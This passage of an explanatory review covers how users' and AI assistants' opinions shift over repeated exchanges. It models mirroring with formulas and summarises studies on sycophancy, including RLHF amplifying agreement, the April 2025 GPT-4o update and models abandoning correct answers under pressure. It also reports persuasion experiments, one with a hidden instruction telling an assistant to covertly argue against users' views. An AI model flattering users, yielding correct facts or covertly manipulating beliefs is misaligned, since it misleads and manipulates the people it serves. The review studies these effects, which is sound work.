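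The researchers then built chains on a computer by using one person's answer as the advice for the next. In chains of only Americans, Brown was the most common answer, at 42%. Once 10–20% of a chain was Australian, the most common answer was Turnbull. In chains that were 90% Australian, the Americans chose Turnbull 47% of the time and Brown only 24%. The Australians changed their answers much less.

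This is good evidence that people with firm views have more influence in a chain, although the participants never interacted. It also shows that such influence can be useful, since the Australians knew more about the subject and helped the Americans give better answers. The all-American chains fit the theory less well, since Americans who stated their probabilities directly had given Brown only 23%. Navarro and colleagues suggest that people may have recognised his name.

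### A user and an assistant who take turns

The same reasoning can be applied to one user and one assistant. The model below is an illustration and not a published result. The user and the assistant strictly alternate. On each turn, one side hears $n$ examples from the other, updates from its original prior, and gives $n$ examples back. The user has prior strength $s_u$ and prior mean $m_u$, and the assistant has $s_m$ and $m_m$. In the long run, the user's average estimate $u$ and the assistant's average estimate $a$ must satisfy

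$$u = \frac{s_u m_u + n\,a}{s_u + n}, \qquad a = \frac{s_m m_m + n\,u}{s_m + n}.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$u = \frac{s_u(s_m+n)\,m_u + n\,s_m\,m_m}{s_u s_m + n(s_u+s_m)}.$$

Swapping the subscripts gives the assistant's estimate. If the user has the Beta(2,1) prior, the assistant has the Beta(1,10) prior and $n$ is 10, the user ends at about 30% and the assistant at 19%. The user has moved 37 points and the assistant 10. As $n$ grows, both approach 21%, the average of the two prior means weighted by the priors' strengths. If $n$ is very small, each side stays close to where it started.

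This is a two-person case of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of how opinions spread. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) explains that each person in the model has a fixed innate opinion and expresses a mixture of it and other people's opinions. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that no opinion in the model can leave the range of the opinions people started with. Taking turns can therefore produce a compromise, but on average it can't make the user or the assistant more extreme than both were at the start. If either does become more extreme in practice, something other than taking turns must be causing it.

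One possible cause is that language models distort the opinions they pass on. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the distortion differed by model family. Two GPT models exaggerated opinions on both sides, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly exaggerated negative ones, and Llama 4 Scout shifted everything in the negative direction. When simulated agents in a group freely adopted one another's opinions, these distortions could build up over 20 rounds into a confident consensus on the wrong answer. The distortions had much less effect on agents that kept returning to their initial opinions.

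In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of distortion on political and social questions. They gave a model a proposition such as "We should increase fuel tax" and one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote a short argument for that position, and a fresh copy of the model had to identify the position from the argument. Over 112 propositions, GPT-5.4 recovered the two strong positions at least 98% of the time, but "agree" only 15% of the time and "disagree" only 14%. When it missed these, it almost always chose the stronger version of the same view. Asking it to check its work as an impartial reviewer and to reason for longer raised its overall success rate from 59% to 78%.

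No users took part, so these results do not show that users become more extreme. People may also read the arguments differently from the model. When nine people labelled 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on one proposition, most of them recognised the mild disagreement as mild, although the model had classified it as strong. The exaggeration may therefore matter most when one model summarises what another wrote.

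### When only the user remembers

The alternating model assumes that the user forgets each exchange before the next one begins. In a more realistic version, which is also an illustration, she keeps her conclusions while the assistant starts each session from the same weights. The assistant's answers now depend partly on what she says. Its *mirroring weight* $k$, from 0 to 1, is the share of the answer that follows her stated view instead of the model's own prior. If her current estimate is $u$, the examples it gives have an average of $k\,u + (1-k)\,m_m$.

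By the start of session $t$, she has her original prior and $(t-1)n$ examples from earlier sessions, so her belief has a strength of $s_u + (t-1)n$. She combines it with $n$ new examples. The part of the answer that mirrors her leaves her estimate where it was, and only the remaining share, $1-k$, moves her towards the model. Session $t$ therefore multiplies the expected gap between her estimate and the model's prior by

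$$1 - \frac{(1-k)\,n}{s_u + t\,n}.$$

Suppose the film-goer believes that 60% of new films run more than two hours, while the assistant's prior is 30%. Her prior strength is 20, as if she had already checked 20 films, and the assistant describes ten films in each session.

| Mirroring weight | Share of the gap left after 20 sessions | Her estimate after 20 sessions | Sessions needed to halve the gap |
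|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 33% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 40% | 7 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 49% | 75 |

If $k$ is less than 1, she eventually reaches the assistant's prior, however strong her own was. With full mirroring ($k = 1$), the expected gap never closes. The forgetful user ended at a compromise because she returned to her original prior on every turn. *Bayesian Belief Layer* describes the same effect in its agents, which are drawn back towards their initial opinions only when they gradually forget what they have heard. The assistant's weights do not change between sessions, so its prior stays fixed while the user, who remembers earlier sessions, moves towards it.

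But this can take a very long time. At a mirroring weight of 0.8, halving the gap takes 75 sessions, and halving it again takes roughly 2,400 more, because with every session she has more past examples to weigh against the new ones. Her own prior would therefore still strongly influence what she believes over any realistic period of use. The formula describes only the average, and individual users could move faster, slower or in the other direction, depending on which examples they happen to see.

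The model makes two strong assumptions about the user. The first is that she treats every example as an independent observation. This is a mistake, because all the examples come from the same weights and each adds less new information than the last. If she counted each example as a tenth of an observation, half of the gap would remain after 20 sessions even without mirroring.

The other assumption is that she has no other source of information. Suppose she also looks up the running times of two randomly chosen films between sessions. She then ends up somewhere between the assistant's prior and the truth. Without mirroring, the truth has a weight of 2/12, or 17%, because the assistant supplies ten examples for every two she finds. At a mirroring weight of 0.8, the truth has a weight of one half, because the assistant's ten examples pull her towards its prior only as much as two would without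 mirroring. In this model, outside evidence influences her more when the assistant mostly agrees with her, but she also learns more slowly when the assistant is right.

The initial gap between the two priors may also be small. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between the biases of language models' forecasts and those of forecasts people made on the site Metaculus before ChatGPT existed. It attributes the correlation to the models learning human biases from their training data. If a user and an assistant share a mistake, it makes little difference whose prior wins, and the assistant may make the user less likely to notice the mistake.

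### An experiment with faces

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied people's responses to an AI system trained on other people's answers. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

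The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad. To find out why it exaggerated the bias, they trained it on two other kinds of labels. When the labels were correct except for a 3-point bias towards "sad", the network's bias was also 3 points. When the labels were random with the same bias, it classified every set as sad. If the data contain little useful information, always giving the most common answer reduces errors.

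A new group of 50 people then did the task. On their own, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. Glickman and Sharot measured the answers people gave before seeing the network's answer for that set of faces, so simple copying can't explain the results. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 51% in the first of six blocks to 61% in the last.

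The network never adjusted to the person, so this setup resembles the model of the remembering user with a mirroring weight of 0. On average, people moved about three quarters of the way from their own starting point to the network's 65%. The amplification came from training the network, and the people who used it then learned much of its exaggerated bias.

Several controls help explain why people moved so far. When people learned from other people instead of the network, their bias didn't grow significantly (51.5%, compared with 50.6% beforehand). The researchers also swapped the labels. By the last block, people chose "more sad" 55% of the time, whether they saw the network's answers labeled as human or human answers labeled as AI. The content of the answers and the belief that they came from an AI therefore both contributed to the learned bias.

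The label had a particularly large effect on whether people changed an answer immediately. They did so in 33% of disagreements with the network and 11% of disagreements with a person, but in 32% of disagreements with a person whose answers they thought came from an AI. In terms of the model above, people seem to count an answer as more observations when they believe it comes from an AI.

### Dots and financial managers

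People moved less in another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were going to the right. One algorithm overestimated the percentage by 25 points on average. After 30 trials with it, people's overestimates had risen only from 0.6 points to 2.7. In a longer follow-up with 50 people, the increase averaged 5 points, only a fifth of the algorithm's error. People could see the dots for themselves, and an error of 25 points may have been easier to notice than the network's bias about faces.

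People became more accurate when the algorithm always gave the right answer. Their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, and by 3.6 points in a longer follow-up. People said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured effects were about the same size. Surveys that rely on users' own reports of an assistant's influence could therefore miss much of it.

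The researchers also tested a social judgement with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. They asked 100 people which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, before and after showing them these pictures. The share who chose the white man rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%.

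### Stories written by people and AI

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study of short stories written by chains of people, AI or both. In each chain, a planner made an outline, a writer turned it into a draft, a reviewer commented on the draft and a reviser rewrote it. The review and revision were then repeated once. Some chains consisted only of people and others only of GPT-4 Turbo. In the rest, people took one of the four roles and the model took the other three. After removing contributions that people seemed to have written with AI or copied from elsewhere, the researchers had 427 versions of stories, to which 333 people had contributed.

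They measured diversity by how much stories from different chains differed when they began from the same writing prompt. This gives a rough idea of whose habits shaped the text, because people's ideas vary while copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. Chains of people scored 0.53 and chains of AI scored 0.19. The mixed chains came in between:

| Human role | Diversity of the final stories |
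|---|---|
| Reviser | 0.40 |
| Planner | 0.36 |
| Writer | 0.28 |
| Reviewer | 0.21 |

People had the most influence when they revised the story, partly because no AI stage came after their final revision. A person's plan also had a lasting effect. Drafts based on human plans and drafts that people wrote from AI plans were about equally diverse, but the human-written drafts lost more of that diversity as the model revised them. Human comments made almost no difference, and stories that received them were about as similar to one another as those written entirely by AI.

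In chains made only of people or only of AI, people were also more likely to remove parts of the plot or change the role those parts played, while the model mostly reworded and elaborated what was already there. So the model can keep a person's idea while changing much of how she expressed it. This may not hold for newer models, because GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date. However, raising the model's randomness made its stories more diverse, as did giving each copy a different persona, but they were still less diverse than people's.

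Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, found a stronger human influence in a communication game. Pairs of players developed an artificial language for telling each other which object they meant. Languages developed by two models differed slightly from those developed by two people. When a person played with a model, the resulting vocabulary was more like the human ones. The players had to understand each other to succeed, which may have given both sides a reason to adapt.

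### How far these results apply to opinions

The face experiment is the closest of these to repeated use of an assistant, but its figures probably don't carry over to opinions. Few people have a firm view about the average mood of 12 faces they saw for half a second. On a moral or political question, they may have years of experience and friends who agree with them, which would make their prior much stronger. It would then be surprising if they moved three quarters of the way to the AI's position. On the other hand, the network could only output "more happy" or "more sad", whereas an assistant can give reasons and answer objections. The experiment with financial managers measured something closer to an everyday belief, which changed by about six percentage points.

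Glickman and Sharot also did not test whether the changes lasted, so they haven't shown opinion drift. The story experiment is less relevant to opinions, since it measured differences between texts and did not test whether contributing to a story changed anyone's beliefs. It is more relevant to cases where people ask an assistant to write up their views for others. Liu and colleagues suggest studying chains of models and people as a next step in their work on political and social positions.

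The most important difference is that the AI systems in Glickman and Sharot's experiments did not respond to the person's own view, whereas conversational assistants often do. Predictions about opinions therefore depend heavily on how much real assistants mirror their users' views.

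## How far assistants move toward their users

The film-goer's final view depends heavily on how much the assistant mirrors its user. After 20 sessions, 9% of the gap between them remains with no mirroring, and 64% remains with a mirroring weight of 0.8. Real assistants follow their users to some extent, partly because of how companies train them and partly because of what users write during a conversation.

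### How preference training rewards agreement

Ethan Perez and colleagues documented sycophancy in language models in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues linked it to people's preferences, finding that when answers are similar in truthfulness and other qualities, people are more likely to prefer the one that fits the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference training, can turn such a preference into a strong tendency in the model.

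The process begins with people choosing between pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the standard Bradley–Terry version, if raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time, the agreeing answer scores higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Training then shifts the assistant towards high-scoring answers. In an idealised form,

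$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every agreeing answer scores 0.41 more than every correcting one. Each unit of $\beta$ then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The table applies this to two hypothetical models, one that agreed with a false claim half the time before training and one that almost never did.

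| Training pressure ($\beta$) | Agreement, starting from 50% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 88% | 7% |
| 10 | 98% | 37% |

Raters who prefer agreement only 60% of the time can therefore produce a model that almost always agrees. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly disappears when the model is already confident in its own answer. That holds under light training, but in this example strong training pushes the confident model toward agreement too.

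Scores vary among both agreeing and correcting answers, and training favours agreement when agreeing answers are over-represented among those with high scores. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can make agreement more common even if correcting answers score better on average. If raters favour whatever view the user holds, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly from data in which both sides of a debate appear, even if the raters don't lean towards either side.

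To see how often real reward models favour agreement, researchers added a wrong belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, having an assistant write several answers and keep the highest-scoring one made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers. On the others, the majority, the reward favoured correcting the user, and this procedure made agreement rarer. All the questions had known answers, though, and raters may reward disagreement less when nobody can look up who is right.

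Training for warmth can have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared models before and after this training. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. It was also 6.8 points higher when users stated no belief, so only about four points of the difference seem to come from extra agreement.

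Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may believe the misconception in the prompt. They have not tested this, but chatbot users do rate answers to their own prompts when they click the thumbs-up button.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The company later said that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI could see there was a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

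The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made things worse. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first statement, which said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This fits the theory well, but OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

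OpenAI's model did well on standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt it was "slightly off", but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the users' reactions. Those reactions were unlikely to reveal sycophancy, since they reflected the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

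The Sunday-night fix did not change the model's weights, but OpenAI says it was meant to undo much of the harm quickly. How much an assistant agrees with its users depends on the text in its context window as well as on its training.

### When a user states an opinion

Most studies of sycophancy add a user's opinion to a question and check whether the model's answer changes. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found that a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. Batista and Griffiths also cite SycEval, a 2025 test using medical and mathematical questions, which classed 58.2% of cases as sycophantic. Models went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases, so about three quarters of what SycEval counted as sycophancy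 did not involve giving up a correct answer.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether models agree in order to please the user, using Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. Models followed the user more often than a neutral third party, but they followed experts and reference works far more often than the user. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to choose the source's.

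The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, so the agreement did not seem to depend on the user seeing the answer. Preference training could still be a cause, since it may have led models to give users' claims too much weight whoever reads the answer.

Opus 5 is less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 partly because it is less likely to change its answer at all, even when that answer is wrong. In another comparison, half of the suggestions were right and corrected a mistake by the model. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. These rates rose to 27% and 98% when the suggestion came from a credible source.

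Sycophancy and openness to correction also depend on some of the same weights. In two small open models, the researchers zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

### Repeated pressure

*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of how assistants respond when a user keeps insisting on a false claim. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona wrote 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation with each of seven models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed the false claim in four of its 5,000 responses (0.08%). GPT-3.5 did so in 12.3%, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and the other four in less than 1.5% each.

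GPT-3.5 affirmed three of the 100 claims at the first prompt and 18 at the fiftieth. In some conversations it alternated between rejecting a claim and accepting it. The percentages slightly overstate how often models affirmed the claims, because the researchers also counted responses that rejected the claim but introduced another significant falsehood. All seven models are long out of date.

The researchers then showed each model its own mistaken responses in a new conversation. Four models corrected all their mistakes, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four, according to the University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*. So for most of the models, the agreement was a temporary effect of the accumulated conversation, and the weights still favoured the right answer. A lasting change would require retraining.

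*SPINE* (2026) applied sustained pressure to newer models and found that, for every model, the share of correct positions abandoned rose with the number of turns. This share can't fall, because it counts every position a model gave up even once, including those it later returned to. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 held out best among the commercial models. Sonnet 5 had followed users readily in the multiple-choice test, so results from one kind of test evidently don't reliably predict results from another.

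Models were also better at resisting unethical requests than false premises. *SPINE* suggests that safety training teaches models to refuse unethical requests, while no comparable training teaches them to defend a correct fact against a persistent user.

### Memory and long histories

Stored memory does not always increase agreement, as Jain and colleagues' mixed results showed. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. The review *Playing with the dials of belief* argues that longer histories strengthen mirroring because the model's answers increasingly follow the user's framing and language.

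In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) tried to measure such effects over many sessions. Their benchmark contains 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions about health, politics, personal values and products. In some sessions the user meets new evidence, and in others the conversation nudges her without any. Seven models, all now old, had to identify what the user believed at each point. GPT-4o was best at following evidence-based changes, scoring 0.83 out of 1 when it could retrieve earlier sessions, but it scored only 0.61 for resisting drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 for following changes and 0.81 for resisting drift. Retrieval generally helped models follow real changes and had little effect on the drift score.

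Myakala and colleagues tested how well models predict the beliefs of scripted users. They conclude that these models already mirror and reinforce their users' beliefs, but the benchmark didn't measure whether the models' own answers moved or whether they influenced anyone. The drift score is also flawed because it multiplies the change the model predicts by the actual change in the user's belief. If the user's belief stays the same, the model gets full marks whatever it predicts.

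### Facts, moral judgements and advice

Assistants move least toward their users on facts that are easy to find. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected eleven common myths about vaccines, even when the user wrote as a "convinced believer", though their answers to believers were more complex and harder to read. But BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate science when users pushed back.

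Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compared how user push-back affects models' moral judgements and their arithmetic. They gave each of eleven recent models a question and an answer it had already committed to, added one line of push-back, and asked it to answer again. They repeated the exchange without the push-back to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. On questions where the models' own answers were divided, a user's contrary opinion affected moral judgements more than arithmetic by 61 points for GPT-5-mini and 65 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Other models did not follow this pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave way on arithmetic across almost the whole test, with an effect of about 70 points.

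Assistants everywhere seem to agree with users who ask for advice about personal decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* asked 102 models from 17 companies for advice on choices people were facing.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model gave more considerations for the person's initial leaning than against it. Some of this may be reasonable, since people usually know things about their situation that favour the option they prefer. The study found no trend over time. A Stanford study reached a different conclusion, according to Gubailovsky's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. It retested known weaknesses of language models and found that nearly half had disappeared, but that sycophancy had grown. It is therefore unclear whether newer models agree with users more, and the answer may depend on the kind of agreement.

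### Why a rate of agreement is not a mirroring weight

A mirroring weight measures how far an answer moves, but most tests record only whether it changes sides, which also depends on where the model started. Suppose two models both have a mirroring weight of 0.2, and a user thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true. The first model's prior is 55% and the second's is 90%. Their answers become

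$$0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 55\% = 46\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 90\% = 74\%.$$

The first model has switched from "probably true" to "probably false" and the second has not. A test that counts switches would classify the first as sycophantic and the second as firm, even though both gave the user's view the same weight.

Huang and Zhang found that, across ten models, a contrary opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on moral questions where a model's own answers were divided than on questions it always answered the same way. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 25.5 points over all the questions and 91.7 points on the ten where its answers were most divided. Claude Opus 5's answers did not move, even on questions where they were divided.

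The wording of the push-back matters too. Some messages stated the opposite opinion, while others only challenged the answer. How strongly a model responded to one kind was almost unrelated to how strongly it responded to the other (a correlation of −0.01). For example, a contrary opinion moved GPT-5-mini by 38 points, but a mild challenge moved it by only 5. A bare challenge gives the model no position to move towards, so a change of answer after one cannot show how much weight the model gives the user's view.

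Not every change of answer is a concession to the user. When users pushed back on arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers much more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones after a user stated a contrary opinion. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that models with similar failure rates can fail for different reasons. Its Llama model failed mainly because it didn't know the answer, while its Qwen model failed mainly because it dropped answers it did know.

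*BASIL* (2025) separates agreement from learning by comparing a model's change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires. It finds sycophantic shifts in several models, but the harm depends on how a model normally updates. Agreement usually adds to the error of a model that already reacts too strongly to new information, but it could bring a model that reacts too weakly closer to the Bayesian answer. The comparison requires knowing how informative the user's statement is, which is rarely clear in ordinary conversation.

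### An estimate of the weight

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, come closest to measuring a mirroring weight. They took 349 factual claims, such as that daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious and depressed by a certain amount. For each claim, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 32 prompts that ranged from sceptical to credulous but offered no new evidence. The same two models judged how probable the claim sounded in each prompt ($v$) and in each answer ($c$). For each claim, the researchers then fitted the line

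$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = a + k\,\ln\frac{v}{1-v}.$$

The Pander Score is the average slope $k$ multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the answer doesn't change with the user's view, and 100 means it moves as far as the user's view does. $k$ is the mirroring weight, except that it is calculated from log-odds instead of percentages.

They tested questions and instructions separately. An instruction might be a doctor's request for a report in favour of discharging a patient, on the assumption that the symptoms are harmless. To avoid penalising models for doing ordinary tasks, such as writing one side of a debate, the researchers kept only prompts where the truth of the claim clearly mattered. These are scores for some of the leading models of August 2026:

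| Model | Questions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models in the study scored higher on instructions. Assistants will often write something based on a doubtful assumption that they would dispute if the user asked about it directly. They can avoid this without refusing. When asked to write a sign with an exaggerated health claim, Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign but corrected the number.

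We can use these scores as rough values for the mirroring weight in the film-goer's 20 sessions. With GPT-5.6 Sol's score for questions, about 11% of the gap between her and the assistant would remain at the end, hardly more than with no mirroring. With GLM-5.2's scores, 19% would remain if she asked questions and 51% if she gave instructions. On factual questions, most of these assistants would move a trusting user nearly all the way to their own priors.

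The ranking of models is more reliable than the size of the scores. On questions, every assistant scored 8 to 22 points higher with GPT-5.4-mini's prompts than with Gemini 3 Flash's, which is more than most of the differences in the table. The test also covers only single exchanges about factual claims. The weight could rise under repeated pressure, and it may be quite different for moral questions and personal advice.

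## How far users move toward their assistants

On factual questions most assistants mirror their users only a little, so the beliefs they end up with also depend on how much weight users give the assistant's answers. The film-goer gave them full weight, counting every film the assistant described as if she had looked it up herself. Real users may be more sceptical. Researchers have mostly studied how far users move by instructing assistants to argue for a position, first in writing tools and later in conversation.

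### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused. For half of these people, the assistant argued that social media is good, and for the other half, that it is bad. The model initially tended to drop its assigned opinion when a participant argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. This in effect lowered the weight the model gave to mirroring the participant.

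Participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without its help. Even so, those whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. This effect was 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 59% of the control group. The assistant that criticised social media had an effect of 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. Only 30% of participants thought the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant contradicted their own view, and only 10% did when it supported their view.

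The assistant affected people's posts from the first sentence onwards, which would be unexpected if its arguments had gradually convinced them. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing. *Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes a similar explanation, in which writers rework a suggestion using their own tone and experiences, and the suggestion's framing becomes part of their reasoning. The paper does not establish that this causes the change in opinion.

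The 2023 experiment used a fairly uncontroversial topic and surveyed people only once, in the same session. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found attitude shifts in two further experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, so the effect extends to more divisive questions.

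### Conversations meant to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on conversation. In them, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed a political issue for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. Averaged across conditions, the conversations raised agreement with the model's position by 9.4 points out of 100 compared with a control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed.

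Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. Smaller studies had not found a clear advantage for conversation. In one of them, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Tailoring made little difference in the large experiments either, where giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average. What an assistant remembers about its user may therefore not make it much more persuasive.

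Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points.

A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, which counts as opinion drift.

Views of election candidates seem harder to change. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments by David Rand and colleagues in which 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. Support for its candidate rose by a couple of points out of 100 according to Scientific American, and by nearly four according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. The higher figure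 may refer to people who had opposed the candidate, since the effect was larger among them.

Beliefs in conspiracy theories have moved more. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI produced lasting reductions in these beliefs. In 2025 Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations also reduced them when people thought they were talking to a human. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review in which the average reduction across nine trials was 0.45 standard deviations.

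### When disagreement does not persuade

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue that mattered to them and discussed it with GPT-4.1 in up to four exchanges. The chatbot presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. None of the four combinations changed people's own positions much, perhaps because they had picked issues on which they already had firm views.

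The conversations did change how people felt about the parties. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other was smaller after they talked to an agreeing member of the other party than after they talked to an agreeing member of their own. The difference was 11% of the original gap. When 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, almost all the effects had gone, but people who had met a disagreeing member of their own party still saw that party as further from their own view.

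People moved more in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026). Participants who defended their own view against an AI moved 0.43 standard deviations further towards the other side than those who defended it in an essay. Among participants who had to argue against their own view, those with an AI partner moved no more than those who wrote an essay. This suggests that the AI influenced people by supplying opposing arguments, which participants arguing against their own view had to think of themselves. Only 58 of the 527 participants wrote essays, so these comparisons are imprecise.

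### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the task and made sure people discussed the issue. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes and the issue has to come up naturally.

They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default and offered Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. In the summer of 2026 they emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another assistant could bring their preferences with them. After four weeks, during which trust in the new assistant rose slightly, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to one of three conditions for the next eight weeks:

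- **Covert persuasion** (1,422 people). A hidden instruction told the assistant to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. It was to do so in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation and only where the subject fitted.
- **Control** (1,106 people). The assistant had no such instruction.
- **One overt conversation** (632 people). These users had the same assistant as the control group for eight weeks. In the final survey, a chatbot then openly argued against their view on basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

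Velez and colleagues chose basic income because many Americans probably have no firm view on it and because it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money. Participants in every condition earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. In each condition, 81% of people answered the final survey, so differences in who dropped out are unlikely to explain the results.

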